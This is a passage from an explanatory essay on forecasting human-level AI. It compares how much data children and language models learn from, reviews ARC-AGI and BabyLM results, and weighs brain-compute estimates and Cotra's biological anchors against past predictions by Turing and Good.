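| HLMI (main surveys) | None | Fails if there is any task it cannot do, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Full automation of labour | None | Fails if there is any job it cannot do |
| AGI (OpenAI) | None | Depends on how much paid work it can do |
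| AGI (ARC Prize) | As little experience as a person needs | The proof alone does not settle it |

Muehlhauser's time limit does not limit how much experience a system gets, because a data centre can fit thousands of lifetimes of reading into six months. A forecaster who cares about jobs or scientific discoveries can reasonably ignore the training data, but someone who wants to know whether machines learn as people do has to consider it.

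### A child's words and a machine's

Day-long recordings of American families suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. At 5 million a year, a ten-year-old has heard 50 million. The leading American companies no longer publish the size of their training sets, but Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and four tokens make about three English words:

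36 trillion × ¾ = 27 trillion words

27 trillion ÷ 50 million = 540,000

The network therefore had about half a million times as many words as the child. The range for children gives ratios from about 390,000 to 1.35 million. An adult who read for two hours a day for sixty years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 660 million words, so the training set equals about 41,000 lifetimes of reading at that rate.

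GPT-3 (2020) was trained on about 300 billion tokens, 4,500 times the child's total. The gap in data grew more than a hundredfold while language models were improving, so their progress is not evidence that they were getting closer to learning from as little data as children do.

LeCun objects that words are a small part of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

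16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much as 36 trillion tokens of text, at three or four bytes each. But successive moments of the same scene are nearly identical, so most of these bytes carry little new information. Children born blind also learn to speak well, which means that sight cannot be the main reason why a child needs so few words. They do have touch, movement and people who answer them. The objection is much stronger for physical skills, which a text-trained network has no way to practise.

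Another objection is that evolution has already done part of a child's training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which take up 750 million bytes at two bits each. The largest Qwen3 model released in April 2025 has 235 billion weights, which take up about 600 times as much space at two bytes each. A genome is therefore far too small to hold anything like the weights of a trained network, but it could hold a good design for a learner, including its initial wiring, learning rules and drives. Evolution may well explain why children learn from so little data, but engineers would still have to find a design that can do the same.

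The comparison is also unfair because no child learns everything these models learn. Qwen3's training covered 119 languages and dialects, along with computer code and mathematics. This breadth accounts for much of the ratio. It would be fairer to train a network on only as many words as a child hears and measure what it learns.

### Networks on a child's ration

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, does roughly this. Its two standard tracks limit training sets to 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers' call for 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The usual test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are lost" and "the keys is lost". The network passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

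Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon reviewed these experiments in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) and found that networks trained on about as much data as a child receives generally do not reach human level on tests of syntax. They also call it an open question whether such tests measure real grammatical ability. Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that the tests hold people to a higher standard than networks, since a person can judge a sentence without seeing its ungrammatical counterpart.

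The networks also have the advantage of going through the same text several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of practice. Since 2025 the rules have allowed at most ten passes, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they do not limit computation. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people can learn again from their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers did not justify this assumption.

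The text is often not very childlike either. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data was speech addressed to children, and the winner of the smaller track in 2025 used none. This has not mattered much for the scores, and changing to more realistic data has mixed effects. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites work in which speech to children did not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French or German. Presenting simple sentences before complex ones, as parents tend to, did not consistently help either. Letting the network's own predictions determine the order or emphasis of its training helped more.

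BabyLM is good evidence that a network can learn much of the grammar of a language from about as many words as a child hears. This weakens the old argument that children must be born knowing the principles of grammar because they hear too little evidence to learn them. The experiments don't settle the matter, because the networks train on written text and go through it repeatedly. The trillions of further words used to train large language models matter more for other abilities. In 2021 Yian Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on amounts of text ranging from a million words to billions. Most of the grammatical knowledge they tested for appeared within 100 million words, but common-sense knowledge required billions. A ten-year-old has plenty of common sense, so the gap between the amounts of data that networks and children need is hardest to dismiss for this ability.

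### Learning an unfamiliar task

A network trained on a huge amount of data might still learn new things quickly afterwards. François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability separately from stored knowledge. In the original version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People spend about 30 seconds on one of these puzzles and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025.

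In December 2025 the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, according to ARC Prize (2025). The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Some of this improvement may come from practice on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Gemini 3 used the test's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. A company can generate millions of such puzzles and train a model on the solutions, so that the model needs to learn much less during the test.

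ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players must work out the rules, the controls and the goal for themselves. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. People can solve all the games, usually within a few minutes.

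Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored only 7.78% in July. At that point it clearly had an adult's expertise but did not learn quickly.

OpenAI blamed the test's interface. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Sol's score tripled after OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record when it grew too long. With these changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 99% on the public games from models with unchanged weights.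 The software used made the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan.

Newer models made much of this extra software unnecessary. The scores below are for games that developers could not see in advance.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Own notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
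| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Astra also learned efficiently compared with about 500 members of the public, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games.

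*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is too harsh in attributing the higher score to the software around the model. The software preserved Astra's earlier reasoning but gave it no information about the games, and people also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The higher score, 99.9%, is therefore the fairer one to compare with human players' scores as a measure of quick learning. The lower score is still useful as a measure of how well a model can manage with only its own notes.

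The comparison counts moves but not the thinking between them. The Astra run that kept its reasoning cost about $19,000, whereas a human participant received about $13 for each game attempted. The comparison also leaves out what the model learned before the game began. People bring earlier experience to a new game too, but far less than the trillions of words in a model's training.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had concluded that AI reasoning was fundamentally limited to areas that a model's training covered. Astra's results count against the strongest form of this claim, because Astra learned games that nobody had shown it. The results do not fully refute the claim, because the games require logic and planning, which companies train their models on heavily.

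Much smaller networks can also learn to solve such puzzles without any training on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, on about a thousand puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Networks evidently do not always need a vast training set to learn from a few examples, but these can only solve grid puzzles. Vakde calls learning from few samples the most important problem in AI.

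At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. This is consistent with its definition of AGI, which requires learning any skill a person can learn. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

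### Learning that lasts

Language models do most of their quick learning from the prompt, without changing their weights. They can learn much more this way than in 2020, when GPT-3 could pick up a simple pattern from a few examples. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

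The person would still know some Kalamang the following week, while the model would need the book again. Retraining the model after every conversation would take a lot of computation, and a network that trains only on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before.

Engineers mostly get around this by giving models files to write in. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game with short sequences of moves. They record confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and reusable scripts in files that they can reread after the prompt has filled up. The best submission, which had no training on the test games and ran on a single graphics processor, scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

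In Turing's terms, the blank sheets are now files outside the machine. Files work well for facts and procedures that an agent can put into words and find again. They are a poor substitute for practice, which makes a person faster and surer without having to look things up. The models' scores when they had only their own notes suggest that files are unreliable even for storing facts. The best of these scores in December was Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%, about 19 points below the human standard. The test uses short games that a person can finish in about twenty minutes each, so it cannot measure whether the gap would be larger or smaller over months in a job.

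### Learning from the world

Children have no prepared training set. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning from reward, has argued that learning from correct answers "is not something that happens in nature", because squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Rothschild accepts this for answers supplied by a teacher, but suggests that animals may generate their own. An animal could predict what it is about to see or feel and learn from its error, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word.

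A small experiment supports the idea that raw experience contains enough information for learning to begin. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and about two years. The network learned to match words with objects and chose the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours. But the researchers had transcribed the speech, so the network did not have to learn to pick out words from sound, and it could not interact with what it saw.

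Machines remain furthest behind humans in acting on the world. A child learns about eggs partly by breaking them, and most ten-year-olds could make some sort of omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen after one demonstration. In 2026, Zador and his colleagues knew of no robot that could do the same.

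## The brain's computing power as a measure of the distance

To predict when robots will do what they cannot yet do, several forecasters have estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to match a brain, then worked out when computers would become that fast. Engineers have good records of how quickly computers improve, but the brain's computing power is much less certain. Published estimates of it range from 10¹³ to more than 10²¹ operations a second, a factor of more than a hundred million.

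### Scaling up a retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, set out the arithmetic behind his comparison of the retina with robot vision. The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain through a million fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

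1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second (1,000 MIPS)

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or about 10¹⁴ operations a second

Scaling by volume instead of neuron count raises Moravec's estimate a hundredfold. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹². He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This is reasonable, since a larger cell has room for more synapses.

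He also compared the estimate with the brain's memory. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this much memory would correspond to about 100 million MIPS, which agrees with the estimate. The agreement is weak evidence, however. One byte per synapse was a guess, and computers keep to that ratio because customers dislike machines that are short of either speed or memory.

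By 1998 Moravec had been revising his estimate for about 25 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser in the early 1970s, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was then working on stereoscopic vision and found the laboratory's computer far too slow even for that.

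| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | The same | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
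| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date slipped by about 45 years, mainly because he assumed a smaller budget for the computer. On his chart, transistor prices fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ delays the date by ten years. Replacing a project worth a few billion dollars with a $1,000 computer, a factor of a few million, delays it by more than thirty. He lowered the budget because he had stopped believing that anyone would pay for such a project. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. Companies eventually spent billions of dollars on computers for AI, so his first guess about money was better than his later ones, though it was decades early.

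Other accounts give different dates for the same forecasts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. The 2010 date probably refers to a supercomputer. Supercomputers reach a given speed decades before cheap machines do, so a hardware forecast means little unless it includes a price.

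### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound from the brain's parts:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second, counting each bit as one operation. He expected the true requirement to be lower because the brain seems highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

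The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The number of times that speed had to double is

doublings = log₂(target ÷ 1.5 × 10¹²)

Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take between 12 and 18 months.

| Target | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's range | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
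| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |

Bostrom's published dates are up to two years later than this arithmetic gives, but the supercomputer records fall inside both ranges. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, and the American machine Summit passed 10¹⁷ on the standard benchmark in 2018. This is a very good result for a forecast of more than twenty years, especially since he doubted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had much predictive value beyond fifteen years.

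Human-level AI did not arrive in 2005 or 2018. Bostrom had not said that hardware alone would be enough, and he added that AI laboratories might get such machines up to ten years after the first one appeared. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

Bostrom also considered simulating neurons in steps of one millisecond instead of ten, which would multiply the computation by ten but delay the upper date by only three to five years. In 2005 he looked at Blue Brain's far more detailed neurons and put a whole brain of them at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. (The inputs he quotes, 22.8 × 10¹² operations a second for 10,000 neurons, give ten times as much for a brain of 10¹¹.)

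### Why the estimates are so far apart

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to narrow the range. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He asked how much computing power would be enough to do every cognitive task a brain can, given the right software. A more efficient program might need much less, so his figures are not minimum requirements.

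Carlsmith preferred to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs one to a hundred operations to handle each signal, the total roughly matches his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Bostrom's figure of 100 signals a second per synapse was at least fifty times too high as an average. With one signal a second, Bostrom's calculation gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

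Carlsmith gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain. Nobody knows exactly how much computation would fully reproduce what a retina does, and some recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest that Moravec's figure was too low. The retina also differs from the rest of the brain because it does a fixed job close to the senses. Bostrom reported in 2005 that a similar calculation from the early stages of hearing had also given about 10¹⁴, but it has the same weakness.

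Physics gives a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased a second

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith found such arguments persuasive but not airtight. He concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ was below 10%.

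Tim Dettmers's 2015 estimate is higher still, at least 1.075 × 10²¹ operations a second. He reached it by comparing each neuron to a small convolutional network. He attributed almost all of this to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. That makes his figure a poor guide to intelligence. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech, but she was married and had a child.

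| Estimate | Operations per second | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | Every signal at every synapse, at a high firing rate |
| Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Signals at synapses, at realistic rates |
| Dettmers | At least 10²¹ | The processing inside each neuron's dendrites |

Much of this spread comes from a disagreement about the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted started from simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence before adding anything, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. Neuroscientists cannot yet give either group that evidence. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple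 microprocessor that engineers understand completely. The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Dettmers estimated that the fastest supercomputer of the time needed 21 more doublings to reach his estimate of the brain's computing power. He calculated that this would happen in 2037 if each doubling took one year, in 2053 if it took 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it took three years. He thought 2078 was the most realistic because the connections between chips were improving at the three-year rate.

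Hardware has since overtaken nearly all of these figures. According to Carlsmith, in 2020 a V100 chip costing about $10,000 performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The H100, two generations later, performs about 10¹⁵, which is Carlsmith's central figure for a whole brain. *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped enough of Google's AI chips to match the computing power of 2 million H100s. Together these chips perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, twice Dettmers's estimate for one brain. Dettmers would object that they could not sustain this speed on the more demanding benchmark he used. Even so, a lack of raw speed can no longer explain much of the distance to human-level learning.

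### From running a network to training one

Training a network takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a photograph but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec and Bostrom estimated only the computation needed to run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) on the computation needed to train one. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

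Her main calculation has four steps:

1. *Speed.* Cotra took Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient than nature's. The result was 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second.
2. *Size.* Existing networks suggested about 30 FLOP per weight in each subjective second. That implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, roughly the number of synapses in a brain.
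3. *Data.* Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra estimated how many from experiments with smaller ones.
4. *Horizon.* Some examples take longer than others. The "effective horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

Multiplying these together gives

training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, P is the number of weights, and K and α describe how the number of examples grows with P. Suppose that the horizon is 30 seconds and the network needs about one example for each weight. Then training takes

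10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word has a short horizon because it gives useful feedback after about a second. In July 2020 she thought networks trained on such short tasks could do a good deal of paid work, including customer service, routine programming and research assistance. But a network that had to learn how to master new skills might need a whole course of study as a single example. Natural selection had shaped such abilities with feedback only once per generation. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible.

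Because she was unsure that this was the right comparison, she added others, which she called biological anchors. The "lifetime" anchor uses the computation a brain performs while growing up. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the total is only 10²⁴, about ten times what GPT-3 had needed. Cotra thought this far too low for a machine and raised it. The "genome" anchor gives the network only as many weights as the human genome has bytes, but a very long horizon. The "evolution" anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. It assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm on average. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to the report, gives these medians and weights:

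| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to about 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to about 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (up to about 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None: all of these are too low | – | 10% |

These figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford the computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median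 was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

A rough calculation shows where that date comes from. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a laboratory uses ten times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. Under Cotra's trends after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of her range was around 10³⁵, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. At 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 30 years.

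### Yudkowsky's objection

In a fictional dialogue in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked forecasts based on the brain's computing power. He argued that how much of a resource the brain uses does not determine how much an AI will need. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Evolution found one design, and better designs could need far less computation and worse ones far more. Knowing how to build a mind would change how much computation is needed, and studying neurons cannot show by how much.

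The objection is sound against anyone who treats 10¹⁵ or 10³⁵ as a threshold. It is weaker against Cotra, who spread her estimates over more than ten orders of magnitude because she did not know which comparison was right. Yudkowsky answered that averaging several numbers does not help if none of them has any connection to the truth.

Yudkowsky also noticed that the median was exactly thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people tend to predict AI about thirty years ahead, whenever they make the prediction. *Bio Anchors*, an online index of the debate, reproduces Yudkowsky's verdict: "Look, people keep trying this. It's never worked. It's never going to work." In the same passage, his imaginary opponent from Open Philanthropy fairly replies that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. Its date would therefore not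 keep moving into the future, but it could still be wrong, and 2050 soon looked much too late.

### Faster growth than the forecast assumed

Cotra herself moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, tried to find the error. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had reviewed the report favourably, used figures that John Crox had compiled from Epoch AI's data. They show effective compute growing about 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. (The second number is higher than 2.5 probably because it includes the faster growth in spending that she expected before 2025.) The time needed to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude is

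years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

| Growth per year | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's trends after 2025) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (expected, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold (actual) | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation, so she largely foresaw the boom in data centres. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, which happens to match the total growth she had expected with algorithmic progress included. Her large error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became three times as efficient. Correcting this rate alone raises the expected total growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year and cuts the wait from 22 years to 13.

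Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the forecast. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 70% a year, but Cotra assumed a slower rate. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but could not yet aim at transformative AI. An anonymous blogger, Nostalgebraist, had pointed out at the time how heavily the forecast relied on this one study of image classifiers.

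Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was largely right but that one bad parameter made its forecast wrong. His best evidence is a related model that Tom Davidson published for Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which made the forecast date about ten years earlier, in the early 2040s. When Crox put newer numbers into this model in 2025, the forecast date was about 2030.

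Faster growth accounts for only part of Crox's result. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. To get closer to 2030, Crox also cut the training computation required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research. He based that judgement on watching what the systems could do, without reference to the brain.

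The same problem affects Cotra's anchors. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, from 10²³ in 2020 to about 10²⁹ in 2026. That exceeds her lifetime anchor but is only about a thousandth of her short-horizon anchor. Yet models now finish many software tasks that take a person a working day. If transformative AI is close, it needs less computation than most of her anchors imply, and she was wrong about both the requirement and the growth rate. Transformative AI is still about five years away, even at the faster rate, if her middle anchors are right.

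### Was the method sound?

A critic on the discussion forum LessWrong replied that Alexander had been too generous. Multiplying several guesses to estimate an unknown quantity works well when each guess is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. With five such guesses, the answer will typically be off by a factor of only four or five. But if one guess has nothing to do with the quantity, the answer will be unreliable however careful the others are. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, in which nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation, although what individual worms computed had no bearing on how people evolved.

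Alexander had argued that removing the highest and lowest anchors would barely change the forecast, because they cancel out. The critic compared this to defending an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with new technology. The middle of that forecast might look sensible, but a government would have good reason to distrust the economist. This is a strong argument against trusting the method, but it does not explain the wrong date, since removing the evolution anchor would have left the median nearly where it was.

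They also disagree about whether a new paradigm arrived, as Yudkowsky had predicted. In 2024 companies began to release models that work through a problem at length before answering, which improves the answer without a larger training run. The critic points to estimates that GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from a change that Cotra's model did not include. Alexander thinks this change visibly bent the trend but was too small to count as a new paradigm. Another LessWrong user defended Cotra by arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training. A forecaster can count such reasoning as an algorithmic gain and keep the idea of effective compute,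 but nobody could have predicted its arrival from the trends of 2020.

Newer research suggests a deeper difficulty, which is that much of the gain from better algorithms depends on how much computation is used. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. That rate is close to the threefold annual gain in Crox's figures and about twice the rate for AlexNet. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of these gains. Ho's estimate implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but in small networks the known innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older recurrent networks grows with the amount of computation used.

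Much of what forecasters measured as progress in algorithms therefore appeared only because training runs were also getting larger. The two parts of effective compute are not independent, so extending the trend by multiplying their growth rates can give a misleading forecast. If spending on computers slows, the gain from algorithms will probably slow with it, and 12 orders of magnitude could take much longer than 12 years.

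## Predictions by individuals since 1950

Most people who have predicted human-level AI did much less arithmetic than Cotra. They named a year or a number of years, and often left it unclear what was supposed to happen by then. Scoring a prediction properly requires a date, a target that an outsider could check, and a probability. Without a probability, a prediction can still turn out right or wrong, but nobody can tell whether the forecaster was almost certain or thought the outcome slightly more likely than not.

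Forecast distance is the predicted year minus the year the person made the prediction. It makes predictions from different decades comparable. It also shows who has changed their mind, because if a forecaster always says "in twenty years", the distance stays the same while the predicted year gets later.

Muehlhauser (2016) collected many early forecasts in their original wording, including four by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978, at a cost of around $500 million. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the potential of a small lizard, because getting from there to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, would mostly take more money. In 1965 he thought it "more probable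 than not" that a machine far cleverer than any person would exist by 2000. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, and the time he expected it to take grew from 20 years to 24.

### Turing and Simon

Turing (1950) set an unusually precise target. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The 70% is part of the target, and Turing did not say how confident he was that a computer would reach it.

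A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the memory of a home computer in 2000, so the hardware arrived when Turing predicted, but no program of the time could use it as he had hoped. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. This just met Turing's figure, but the boy's age and nationality excused his ignorance and poor English, and few researchers were impressed. GPT-4.5's result was much more convincing, because judges in the five-minute test run by Jones and Bergen picked out the real person only 27% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models can also pass as human in 15-minute conversations.

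Turing's prediction therefore came true about 25 years late, and with much larger programs than he expected. Llama 3.1, which also met his figure, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance at a harder version of the game, with no questions barred.

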